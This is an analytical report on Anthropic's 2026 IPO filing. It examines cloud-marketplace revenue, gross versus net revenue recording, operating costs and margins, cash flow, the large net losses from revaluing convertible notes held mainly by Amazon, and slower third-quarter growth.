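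In 2025, sales through the two marketplaces rose about 17-fold, while Anthropic's other sales rose about ninefold. The marketplaces accounted for almost half of the added revenue.

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic presented these partnerships as an advantage because the cloud companies have large sales teams and existing customer relationships. It also acknowledged risks, since the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, and they decide how much computing capacity to offer it and how hard to promote its models over their own.

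Amazon and Google also collect payments from customers on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay payments, even from customers who have contracts directly with Anthropic.

### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts the full price of a marketplace sale as its revenue, including the part that the cloud company keeps. Accountants call this gross recording. Under net recording, a company counts only the part it receives. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16, the two methods work like this:

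| | Gross | Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Amazon's fee, as a cost | $16 | – |
| Left to cover Anthropic's other costs | $84 | $84 |

The choice changes revenue but not profit or cash. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half would be $693 million under either method.

Accounting rules limit the company's choice. A seller that controls the service before the customer gets it is the principal and records the full price, while one that only arranges a sale for somebody else is the agent and records its commission. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said two companies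 with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

OpenAI has told investors and employees that gross recording inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report from June that Long Yue cited. That was not true of 2025, when subtracting the $351 million in fees would have reduced revenue by 7.7%, to $4,234 million. But the same percentage of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in June 2026 is about $3.6 billion, so OpenAI's statement is reasonable if it referred to annualised revenue at that time.

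Net recording would reduce revenue by only 6% to 10%, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios. If the cloud companies' share of revenue and their fees were the same in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, net revenue for those six months would be about $15.0 billion instead of $16.3 billion.

Anthropic includes the cloud companies' fees in its costs for sales, marketing and partnerships, which Franzen put at $3.17 billion for the half-year. Even if the fees made up that entire sum, net recording would have reduced revenue by only 19%. Gross recording also explains very little of the growth. With the same 16% fee in both years, net revenue would have risen 11.6-fold in 2025, compared with 11.9-fold under Anthropic's method.

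The effect on comparisons with OpenAI is harder to measure. Axios compared run rates of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, and found that Anthropic would still lead by $19 billion to $21 billion if it switched to net recording. That comparison adjusts only Anthropic's figure. According to Patience, OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through Microsoft. For the same $100 of customer spending, Anthropic would therefore report $100 under gross recording or $84 under net recording, and OpenAI would report about $20.

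Anthropic leads OpenAI by about $20 billion a year in the money each company receives after its partners take their share, and the accounting objection makes little difference to that comparison. Which company leads in customer spending on its models depends on how much Microsoft sells of OpenAI's, because OpenAI's figure has to go up by $80 for every $100 of those sales. Microsoft would need to be selling about $31 billion of OpenAI's models a year to close the $25 billion gap.

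## Costs, operating loss and cash flow in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's operating costs were $16.979 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.84 a year earlier. Its operating loss shrank from $2.14 billion to $693 million because costs, above all compute, grew much more slowly than revenue.

### The operating statement line by line

The figures for revenue, compute and the operating loss come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Franzen reported the personnel and sales lines, rounded to the nearest $10 million. The other entries are calculations.

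| First half of 2026 | $ million | As a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16,286 | 100% |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8,945 | 55% |
| Personnel | about 3,150 | 19% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | about 3,170 | 19% |
| Other operating costs | about 1,710 | 11% |
| Total operating costs | 16,979 | 104% |
| Operating loss | −693 | −4% |

Compute and infrastructure costs are mostly payments for using chips and data centres that other companies own. They were $2,334 million in the first half of 2025, twice that period's revenue, and nearly quadrupled by the first half of 2026. All other costs grew more than eightfold, from about $969 million to $8,034 million. Because revenue grew 14-fold, both fell as a percentage of revenue, compute and infrastructure by 146 percentage points and other costs by 34.

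Personnel costs, including stock-based pay, were $1,857 million in the second quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Rolfes put the workforce at 5,000 in June, so personnel costs for the quarter were about $370,000 per employee.

If the cloud companies' fees were 7.7% of revenue, as in 2025, they came to about $1.2 billion, or two fifths of sales costs. These fees rise with marketplace sales, so they won't shrink relative to revenue unless Anthropic sells a larger share directly or negotiates lower fees. The other $1.7 billion of costs probably includes legal fees, offices and non-cash donations.

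### A loss in the first quarter, a profit in the second

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026). This was the company's first operating profit, according to Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Subtracting the second-quarter profit from the half-year result leaves an operating loss of $1,667 million for the first quarter.

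The second-quarter compute cost in the next table is revenue divided by 2.08, the ratio of revenue to compute cost that Tully (2026) gave in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Anthropic calls this ratio compute efficiency. The other approximate entries are calculated by subtraction.

| | First quarter, $ million | Share of revenue | Second quarter, $ million | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
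| Revenue | 4,731 | 100% | 11,555 | 100% |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3,390 | 72% | about 5,555 | 48% |
| Personnel | about 1,290 | 27% | 1,857 | 16% |
| All other costs | about 1,720 | 36% | about 3,170 | 27% |
| Operating result | −1,667 | −35% | 974 | 8% |

Revenue rose by $6,824 million from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and costs rose by $4,183 million. For each extra dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 32 cents more on compute, 8 cents more on staff and 21 cents more on everything else. The remaining 39 cents first offset the loss and then became profit.

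Revenue growth reduces costs as a share of revenue when many of those costs don't depend on sales. Anthropic must pay its researchers and train its next model regardless of how many requests customers send. Suppose training cost $1.9 billion a quarter and serving customers cost 32 cents per dollar of sales. Compute would then total $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, close to the actual figures. Both inputs are invented, and others would fit too. With these inputs, compute falls from 72% of revenue to 48% without any improvement in chips or software.

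Compute spending per dollar of revenue also fell over a longer period, as the table below shows. Parekh's newsletter post on the filing, *AI* (2026), gives the figures for the first and last quarters. Those in between are calculated from Tully's ratio for the end of 2025 and the $7.33 billion that Reuters reported for compute in that whole year.

| Quarter | Compute, $ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
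| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
| April to June 2025 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
| July to September 2025 | about 2.0 | about $1.45 |
| October to December 2025 | about 3.0 | about $1.45 |
| January to March 2026 | about 3.4 | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | about 5.6 | $0.48 |

Compute spending per dollar of revenue improved little in the second half of 2025, then halved in a single quarter because revenue rose by 132% and compute spending by only about 15%. Anthropic still lost $1.7 billion in that quarter, but most of the improvement that made its later profit possible had already happened.

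"Compute efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, because the ratio would also rise if Anthropic raised its prices or postponed a training run, and neither would make its computing more efficient.

Rolfes suspected that a temporary discount on computing made the second quarter look better than it should have. Anthropic rents a computing complex called Colossus from SpaceX, and it paid a reduced price until the full rate of $1.25 billion a month began in July. Its first profitable quarter therefore coincided with the discount, just when it needed good results for its S-1. But Rolfes also argued that even if the discount explained half of the expected fall in compute spending per dollar of revenue, the other half came from fuller use of the hardware and lower serving costs.

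Without the discount, Anthropic might not have made a profit. A full quarter of Colossus costs $3.75 billion, so a 26% saving would equal the entire $974 million profit. The discount is a much less plausible explanation for the $2.6 billion improvement on the first quarter, which would require a 70% saving. Both percentages would be higher if Anthropic had the capacity for only part of the quarter.

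### The dispute over the adjusted profit

Anthropic adds $2,311 million of stock-based pay and non-cash donations back to its operating loss for the half to get an adjusted operating income of $1,618 million. Nolan gave an adjusted margin of −13% for the first quarter, which implies an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion, compared with an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion in the second. The first quarter was unprofitable and the second profitable with or without the adjustment, which turns a loss into a profit only for the half as a whole.

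Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, separate from the $80 billion loss that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed as a revaluation of notes. The revaluation is irrelevant to how well the business runs. Mowshowitz also pointed to the half's positive cash flow and wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", which is true of the half only if one ignores stock-based pay or looks at cash alone. Anthropic was more cautious and warned investors in the S-1 that "our losses will continue", as Nolan reported.

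Besides the fact that shares cost no cash, a reasonable argument for the adjustment is that the expense can jump or drop for reasons unrelated to current work, because a company spreads the cost of a share award over the period in which the employee earns it. Dina reported that Anthropic's personnel costs fell to $1,711 million in the third quarter because some option awards had fully vested, meaning that employees had finished earning them, and a reader comparing quarters could mistake that drop for a saving.

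The cost to existing owners also looks modest so far. The $2,311 million that Anthropic excluded for the half is about 0.24% of the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May. However, accounting rules generally fix the cost of a share award at its value on the grant date, and Anthropic's valuation has risen so quickly that employees may have received shares worth far more than the recorded expense.

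Stock-based pay is harder to disregard when judging whether the business can pay its own staff. In the third quarter, it made up $1.1 billion of the $1.711 billion personnel cost, or 64%. Few researchers with offers from competitors would stay for the remaining 36%. If Anthropic stopped giving them shares, it would have to replace most of that pay with cash. Buying back shares to protect existing owners from dilution would also use cash.

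Stock-based pay therefore belongs in any measure of profit. The cash-flow statement shows more directly whether customers' payments cover the bills Anthropic pays in cash. The case for excluding the donations is stronger, since Anthropic doesn't need them to make or sell its models, although a programme that matches donations every year is a regular cost.

### Training and serving customers

The compute line combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of training models. The cost of serving customers rises with use because every token takes computing time. Training a new model is a large expense that comes before the model has earned anything, and it does not depend on how many customers later use the model.

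Gross margin requires the cost of serving on its own. The operating statement has a single line for all compute, and the margin depends almost entirely on how one divides it:

| Serving as a share of the compute line | Cost of serving, $ million | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2,236 | 86% |
| 50% | 4,473 | 73% |
| 75% | 6,709 | 59% |
| 100% | 8,945 | 45% |

For the first half, Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The total, $12.1 billion, is $3.2 billion more than the entire compute line, so the two figures cannot both be parts of it. The excess is almost exactly the $3.15 billion Anthropic spent on personnel. Kahn's figures may therefore include staff as well as computing, though the match could be a coincidence.

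The $2.4 billion for serving is more plausible than the $9.7 billion for research. It implies a gross margin of 85%, in line with the Financial Times figure of more than 80% that Dina cited. If it is right and covers only compute, about $6.5 billion of the compute line went on training and other internal work. Kahn reported that the serving cost had risen 135% in a year, which would mean it fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Because the serving and research figures don't fit the compute line, it is unclear whether the S-1 properly separates training from serving, and any gross margin based on these figures is an estimate.

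Comparing the two quarters doesn't show how compute costs divide between training and serving either. The earlier example, with constant training costs and 32 cents of serving costs per dollar of sales, gives a gross margin of 68% in both quarters. But the compute figures would be about the same if serving had cost 57 cents per dollar of sales in the first quarter and 29 cents in the second, while training costs rose from $0.7 billion to $2.2 billion. The first-quarter gross margin would then be only 43%.

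Outside estimates of the margin differ mainly because they are based on opposite assumptions about training. Rolfes's estimate of 44% for the second quarter counted all compute as a cost of serving customers. With the reported figures, the same method gives 28% for the first quarter and 52% for the second. These are minimums, since some of the compute was certainly used for training. The Financial Times figure excludes training and payments to partners. If the partners' share was again 7.7% of revenue, including it would reduce a margin of 80% to about 72%.

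The second-quarter minimum margin of 52% rules out one of Rolfes's guesses, that businesses using the models heavily through their own software might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%. Subscriptions were about a fifth of revenue, so even if they had cost nothing to serve, usage-based revenue would have needed a margin of at least 40% for the total to reach 52%.

A high gross margin would mean that each sale leaves a lot of money for training, but not that Anthropic could keep its customers if it trained less. Many customers can leave at short notice for a better model, so training is a recurring cost of staying in business. The operating result is therefore a better guide to profitability than the gross margin.

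### Why cash flow was positive

Operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. The 2026 inflow was $4.623 billion higher than the operating result, and stock-based pay and non-cash donations account for half of that difference.

| From operating loss to operating cash flow | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −693 |
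| Stock-based pay and non-cash donations | 2,311 |
| Interest and other income | about 1,100 |
| Timing of receipts and payments, and smaller items | about 1,200 |
| Operating cash flow | 3,930 |

The last two amounts before the total are estimates. Interest is excluded from the operating loss but counts towards operating cash flow. After the charges on financing instruments, the net loss is about $1.1 billion smaller than it would otherwise be, and most of that difference is probably interest on the money Anthropic had raised. The final $1.2 billion is the remainder, which includes non-cash costs such as equipment depreciation and the effect of when customers paid Anthropic and when it paid suppliers. Anthropic partly attributed the improvement to the timing of these payments, according to Franzen.

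The cash-flow benefit of paying suppliers later depends on how fast the bills grow. If a data-centre company bills Anthropic $1 billion in June, with payment due in July, the first half includes the cost but not the payment. If the July bill is $1.2 billion and is due in August, Anthropic pays $200 million less in July than it records as a cost. Once the bills stop growing, payments equal recorded costs, and if the bills shrink, payments exceed them.

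Fast growth also reduces Anthropic's cash flow, because customers who pay after using the models owe it more each month. At the end of 2025 they owed $909 million, or 45% of fourth-quarter revenue. At the same percentage of second-quarter revenue, they would have owed about $5.1 billion at the end of June, and the increase would have reduced first-half cash flow by more than $4 billion. For the timing of payments to have raised cash flow overall, customers must have paid faster or further in advance, or Anthropic must have owed its suppliers much more.

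The positive cash flow is therefore only partly repeatable. Anthropic can keep saving cash as long as employees accept shares in place of cash pay. Interest income could rise in the second half of the year, because the $65 billion round came only in late May, but it will fall as the company spends the money. The benefit from timing is the least dependable part. Without it and the interest income, cash flow in the first half would have been roughly $1.6 billion, the same as adjusted operating income.

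Anthropic had used little of its investors' money by June. Parekh put the total it had raised at $141.1 billion and its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion, a difference of $9.4 billion. Tully put the cash at $122 billion, which would make the difference about $19 billion. On either figure, Anthropic still held most of the money, so Rolfes was wrong to write in June that it had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital.

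Free cash flow, which also subtracts spending on equipment and buildings, was about $3.45 billion. It was close to operating cash flow because Anthropic spent only $482 million on such assets. Tully reported that the company now plans to buy some chips itself and equip data centres that others operate. Renting chips reduces operating cash flow, while buying them counts as capital spending. As Anthropic buys more of its hardware, operating cash flow could therefore rise even while the company uses up cash faster, so free cash flow will be the more reliable measure.

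## Why the net loss reached $80.7 billion and then $104 billion

Anthropic's operating loss was less than 1% of its net loss in the first half of 2026. About 90% of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Anthropic had borrowed most of the money through these instruments when investors valued the company at a small fraction of its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The charge used no cash, but it measures a cost to existing shareholders, because noteholders will receive shares worth many times what they lent.

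### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

As in the Tern example, a note that can be converted into a fixed number of shares gains value when the share price rises, and a company that carries the note at fair value records the increase as a loss.

A company normally carries a loan on its balance sheet at roughly the amount it has to repay. US accounting rules also let it make an irrevocable choice, on the day it issues a note, to carry the note at fair value, the price it would fetch in an orderly sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows an $80.7 billion half-year loss* (Mark, 2026) links to an analysis that places Anthropic's notes under this rule, the fair value option in ASC 825. Anthropic might have had a large charge even without choosing fair value, because ASC 815 can require a company to separate the right to convert from the loan and revalue it as a derivative.

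The company must re-estimate the note's value every quarter. A private company has no market price, so it relies on recent funding rounds and valuation models. Accountants call such estimates Level 3. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, written before the public filing, counted them among the hardest judgments in auditing an AI lab.

Suppose a company has 90 million shares and an investor lends it $100 million through a note that can convert into 10 million shares, at a fixed price of $10 each. The example leaves out interest and assumes that the note is always worth as much as those shares.

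| Date | Share price | Value of the note, $ million | Loss recorded, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | $10 | 100 | – |
| End of first year | $30 | 300 | 200 |
| End of second year | $80 | 800 | 500 |
| Listing and conversion | $100 | 1,000 | 200 |

The company records $900 million of losses without paying anyone. At conversion, it removes the $1,000 million debt and adds $1,000 million to shareholders' equity, the part of the balance sheet that belongs to its owners. After subtracting the earlier $900 million of losses, equity is $100 million higher than before the loan, which is the amount of cash the investor paid. Equity would have risen by the same amount if the company had sold 10 million shares at $10 at the start, but the company would not have reported a loss.

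If the share price had instead fallen from $80 to $50 in the third year, the company would have recorded a $300 million gain. Bad news that lowers the share price can therefore raise the net income of a company with many convertible notes.

### The notes and their holders

The $72.4 billion charge covers convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs, according to EconoTimes. A derivative liability is an obligation whose size depends on another price, such as a promise to issue shares on set terms. Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor pays now for shares the company will issue later, usually at its next funding round.

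Amazon is the largest known holder of the notes. It invested $8.0 billion in them between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, and they convert into nonvoting preferred stock. Some had converted by mid-2026. Mark reported that the notes still outstanding on 30 June had a principal (the amount originally lent) of $6.2 billion and a carrying value of $108.6 billion. Amazon held most of them.

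Amazon's own accounts support the figures in Mark's post, which is a short blog entry. Fortune (2026), citing a company filing in April, valued Amazon's notes at $42.2 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. The May valuation of $965 billion included $65 billion of new money, so the company was worth $900 billion without it, or 2.37 times its February valuation. At that multiple, Amazon's notes would be worth about $100 billion, or 92% of Mark's total.

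Anthropic's past charges give a similar result. The gap between its net and operating losses was about $5.3 billion in 2024, and the revaluation charge was about $34 billion in 2025. Adding $72.4 billion for the first half of 2026 brings the total to roughly $112 billion. The outstanding notes were worth $102.4 billion more than their principal, and notes that had already converted, along with the derivatives and SAFEs, could easily account for the difference.

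A value of 17.5 times principal means the notes convert, on average, at a very low price. If we ignore interest and shares issued since, Amazon and the other lenders in effect bought in at a valuation of about $55 billion.

Anthropic also has agreements that could create more such instruments:

- Amazon agreed to a financing facility of up to $20 billion, which becomes available as it delivers computing capacity. By the end of June, $15 billion remained, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Before a listing, Anthropic would draw the money as convertible notes, and afterwards as common stock. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, which would be in May 2029.
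- Google received the right in March 2026 to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting common stock at the IPO price. Any purchase reduces what Google still has to provide under a linked financing agreement.

Before the IPO, the right to buy at the IPO price is worth much less than a note with a fixed price set earlier, because Google would pay the same price as everyone else in the offering. The right has value mainly if the shares jump as soon as trading starts.

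### The rise in valuation

Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold in a little over a year. Fortune reported the March 2025 figure, and Anthropic (2025) reported the September figure. The multiples are calculated.

| Funding round | Valuation, $ billion | Multiple of the previous round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 61.5 | – |
| September 2025 | 183 | 3.0 |
| February 2026 | 380 | 2.1 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 2.5 |

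A larger multiple can produce a smaller charge if the valuation starts from a lower base. Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025, yet its net loss for the first nine months of that year was about $25.1 billion. The May 2026 round raised the valuation by a smaller multiple but added $585 billion to it.

Most of the first-half charge therefore came in the second quarter. Amazon's notes were worth $42.2 billion at the end of March, and all lenders' notes together were worth $108.6 billion at the end of June. If other lenders held few of the notes, the total value rose by up to $66 billion in those three months. Anthropic probably had its largest quarterly net loss in the second quarter, which was also its first quarter with an operating profit.

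Anthropic recorded another large charge, of $21.9 billion, in the third quarter without a new funding round. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that the company attributed most of it to the rising value of the notes. If the whole charge related to the notes and none of them converted, they were worth about $130.5 billion by 30 September, 20% more than in June. That would value the company at nearly $1.2 trillion seven weeks before the listing.

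### Adding up the net losses

The fair-value charge and the operating loss account for $73.1 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half net loss. Franzen found a further charge of $8.72 billion in the cash-flow statement, under non-cash items on other financial instruments. Adding it brings the total to $81.8 billion, about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had about that much other income after tax.

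| $ million | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −693 | −567 | −1,260 |
| Fair-value changes | −72,400 | −21,936 | −94,336 |
| Other charges on financial instruments | −8,720 | −1,492 | −10,212 |
| Interest and other income, after tax | 1,065 | 704 | 1,769 |
| Net loss | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 |

The first-half figures for fair-value changes and other charges are rounded, so the $1,065 million could be off by about $50 million. That figure, both smaller third-quarter items, and every nine-month figure except the net loss are calculated.

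The $8.72 billion comes from a different statement, so it could in principle already be part of the $72.4 billion. If it were, the reported loss would require another $7.7 billion of net expenses. Interest on notes with a principal of $6.2 billion could not account for that much, especially at a company whose cash far exceeds that principal.

The remainder is much more plausible if the two charges are treated as separate. An average cash balance of $53 billion earning 4% a year would bring in $1,065 million in six months. Anthropic held at least $122 billion at the end of June, but it received $65 billion of that only in late May.

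The $8.72 billion cannot be part of the operating loss either, because compute, personnel and sales accounted for all but about $1.7 billion of operating costs.

The operating loss and the fair-value charge account for all but $788 million of the third-quarter net loss. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports adjusted net income of $3,167 million, which is $704 million more than adjusted operating income. If Anthropic excluded the same stock-based pay and donations from both measures, along with all charges on financing instruments, the $704 million is interest and other income after tax. Other charges on financial instruments must then have been about $1.5 billion, the sum of the $788 million and the $704 million.

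The fair-value changes for the first half and the third quarter total $94.3 billion, consistent with the $94 billion accounting charge reported in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The operating loss and revaluation charge for 2025 also add up to within $0.1 billion of that year's net loss. The net loss was about $13 billion in the first half of 2025, $12,138 million in the third quarter, and about $16.9 billion in the fourth. The first-half figure is the nine-month loss minus the third-quarter loss, and the fourth-quarter figure is the annual loss minus the nine-month loss.

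### Amazon's gains

Anthropic's losses on the notes are gains for the investors who hold them. Amazon's reported profits have risen sharply with Anthropic's valuation, but mostly because of an investment other than the notes.

Amazon owns both notes and preferred stock in Anthropic and accounts for them differently. It treats the notes as debt that it could sell. It records gains in their value in other comprehensive income, which is outside net income, and moves them into net income only when the notes convert. For preferred stock without a market price, Amazon keeps the old value until a new transaction, such as a funding round, shows a different price. It then records the whole change in net income.

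The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* put Amazon's pre-tax gain on Anthropic at $16.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report on the two parts of that gain. The higher price of the preferred stock contributed $12.3 billion, and the conversion of some notes after the February funding round released another $4.5 billion.

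In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income, primarily from Anthropic. That was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), $50.5 billion of that other income was an upward adjustment.

Amazon's stock holdings account for that adjustment almost exactly. Amazon held $32.0 billion of preferred stock at the end of March. In the second quarter it bought another $5 billion of Series G stock, the class sold in the February round. If it paid the February price, the $37 billion total would be worth $87.6 billion at the May price, a gain of $50.6 billion.

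Amazon's stock purchase may also explain part of Anthropic's separate $8.72 billion charge. Amazon paid $5 billion for stock that was worth about $11.8 billion by late May. A company that promises to sell shares below their current value may have to record the difference as a loss.

Amazon's Anthropic gains for the first half come to about $70 billion, close to Anthropic's $72.4 billion fair-value charge, but the two figures are mostly unrelated. Anthropic doesn't revalue its preferred stock through net income, so the largest part of Amazon's gain has no matching loss at Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors wrote that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge" and gave Amazon's $12.3 billion gain as an example. That is true of notes, but the $12.3 billion gain came from preferred stock.

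In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded a charge of $21.9 billion, but Amazon (2026) mentioned no new Anthropic gain when it explained its results. Amazon said its net income had fallen slightly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of such gains. No funding round had changed the price of the preferred stock, and any increase in the value of the notes did not count toward Amazon's net income.

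Other investors also revalue their stakes in Anthropic. The investment fund Destiny Tech100 valued its indirect holding of Anthropic preferred stock at $134 million, about 18% of the fund's assets, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The fund's shareholders benefit when Anthropic's valuation rises, but the holding doesn't add to Anthropic's loss either.

### Similar charges at OpenAI

OpenAI's net loss in 2025 was also far larger than its operating loss. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited figures public, and the Financial Times verified them. The third row and the percentages in the table are calculated.

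| 2025, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 13.07 | 4.59 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Net effect of all other items | −39.5 | −33.9 |
| Net loss | 60.4 | 41.97 |
| Operating loss as a share of net loss | 35% | 19% |

Cape Fear Advisors attributed OpenAI's $39.5 billion to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments. The inference is reasonable given the size of the gap, but OpenAI's explanation may be more complicated. Reuters took the $34 billion revaluation figure for Anthropic directly from the draft prospectus.

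Operating losses are more useful than net losses for comparing the two businesses. Relative to revenue, the companies' operating losses were similar in 2025, at $1.60 per dollar for OpenAI and $1.76 for Anthropic. Anthropic's net loss per dollar of revenue was about twice OpenAI's, at $9.15 compared with $4.62, mainly because of differences in how each company had raised money and how fast its valuation had changed.

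Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was a third larger than OpenAI's for all of 2025, but its operating loss for those six months was one thirtieth of OpenAI's for the full year.

### Whether the loss is "only accounting"

A PitchBook analyst said the charges were distinct from the costs of running the business (EconoTimes, *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss*, 2026). The analyst is correct, and the revaluation would have been smaller if the company had done worse.

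Some investors saw the notes as deceptive. Mark quotes a social-media post that accused Anthropic of hiding all its expenses, "$108 billion worth", in notes that convert at the IPO. Mark compares the notes to the dot-com boom, when young companies paid suppliers in shares to keep their cash spending low, but acknowledges that Anthropic discloses its operating costs separately.

The accusation is based on confusing the notes' value with the money Anthropic received. Investors lent $6.2 billion on the outstanding notes, so that is the most Anthropic could have spent from them. If it spent the money on computing, the cost appears in its operating expenses. Anthropic never received the other $102.4 billion, which is the increase in the value of the shares promised to lenders.

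The comparison with the dot-com boom is fairer in that Amazon is a supplier as well as an investor, and it makes its financing facility available as it delivers computing capacity. Amazon could charge Anthropic less for compute if it expected to earn more on its notes. Anthropic would then report part of the real cost of compute below the operating line, as a loss on the notes. The reported terms don't reveal such a discount, but they also don't include the price Amazon would have charged a customer in which it had no stake.

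Existing shareholders bear the cost of the notes through dilution, which means their share of the company shrinks when new shares are issued. The size of that cost depends on what Anthropic would have done without the notes.

The notes cost the original shareholders far more than an ordinary loan would have. In the earlier example, they keep 90% of a company worth $10 billion at the listing, or $9 billion. If the company had instead taken an ordinary loan and repaid the $100 million, they would have had $9.9 billion. The $900 million difference equals the company's total recorded losses.

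Anthropic's notes were worth $102.4 billion at the end of June, or about 11% of its $965 billion valuation. Repaying the principal would have taken 0.6% of that valuation. If the valuation counted the notes as shares, an employee who owned 1% of the company before conversion would own about 0.89% afterwards.

The notes may have cost existing shareholders no more than selling shares at the time would have. If Anthropic had sold shares instead, the new investors would have owned about the same percentage of the company and made about the same gain, but Anthropic would not have reported that gain as a loss. Selling shares is a more realistic alternative than borrowing at ordinary interest rates, because few lenders would have lent billions of dollars on those terms to a young company with large losses.

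It is therefore fair to call the loss "only accounting" when describing when and where it appears, but the dilution is real. Anthropic's early shareholders also gave up a large part of the later gains on all the stock the company sold cheaply in earlier rounds, and the accounts show no loss for that.

Converting the notes should reduce existing shareholders' ownership more than their voting power. Amazon's notes convert into non-voting stock, and the cover of Anthropic's third amendment describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, so Amazon would share fully in any profits without voting on most matters. Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

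### What happens to the notes at the listing

Mark reported that the notes convert into stock at the IPO, subject to limits that include a 12% cap for Amazon. When a note converts, Anthropic removes the debt from its balance sheet and adds the same amount to shareholders' equity. If all the notes converted, equity would rise by more than $100 billion without Anthropic receiving any cash. Conversion would not reverse the past losses, but the converted notes could not cause new ones.

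Anthropic must first revalue the notes one last time. The accounts to 30 September use the notes' value on that date, so any increase between then and 19 November, when the shares began trading, belongs in the fourth quarter. If the notes were worth $130.5 billion at the end of September, each 10% rise in the share value adds about $13 billion to the net loss.

The size of that charge depends on which share price applies. The IPO price of $83 valued the existing company about 23% higher than the third-quarter charge implies, which would mean a final loss of about $30 billion. At the opening market price of $111.50, the loss would be about $85 billion. Both estimates assume that every note was still outstanding and rely on a rough calculation of the September valuation. Either would bring the 2026 net loss above $130 billion unless the rest of the business made a very large profit in the fourth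 quarter.

Amazon's 12% cap could prevent some of its notes from converting at the listing, if the cap applies to its whole stake. Amazon's notes and preferred stock were together worth $74.2 billion in the spring, or 19.5% of the $380 billion valuation. The cap might also explain why so few notes converted after the February round. Amazon's preferred stock rose in value by $17.2 billion that quarter, and the price change accounted for $12.3 billion of that. The notes that converted were therefore worth about $4.9 billion, compared with the $42.2 billion that remained.

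Any notes still outstanding after the listing would continue to affect Anthropic's net income every quarter, with their value now based on the public share price. If half of them remained, a 10% rise in the share price would cause a loss of about $6.5 billion or more, and a 10% fall would produce a gain of the same size. The cap may instead apply only to voting shares. Amazon could then convert all its notes into non-voting stock, and their revaluations would end in the fourth quarter.

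## The third quarter: slower growth and a return to operating loss

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, up 1,127% from a year earlier. Quarterly revenue growth was 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, ABC News reported, mostly because its convertible notes had risen in value again.

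Falling prices explain part of the slower growth. The operating loss came mainly from computing capacity rented at short notice and from shares promised to charities. Both costs could fall, but Anthropic's margins will recover only if its computing gets cheaper at least as fast as its prices fall.

### How much growth slowed

Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, so the increase in dollars is a better test of whether growth is slowing. Anthropic's dollar increase in revenue also fell, from $6,824 million in the second quarter to $5,401 million in the third. It had never fallen before, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

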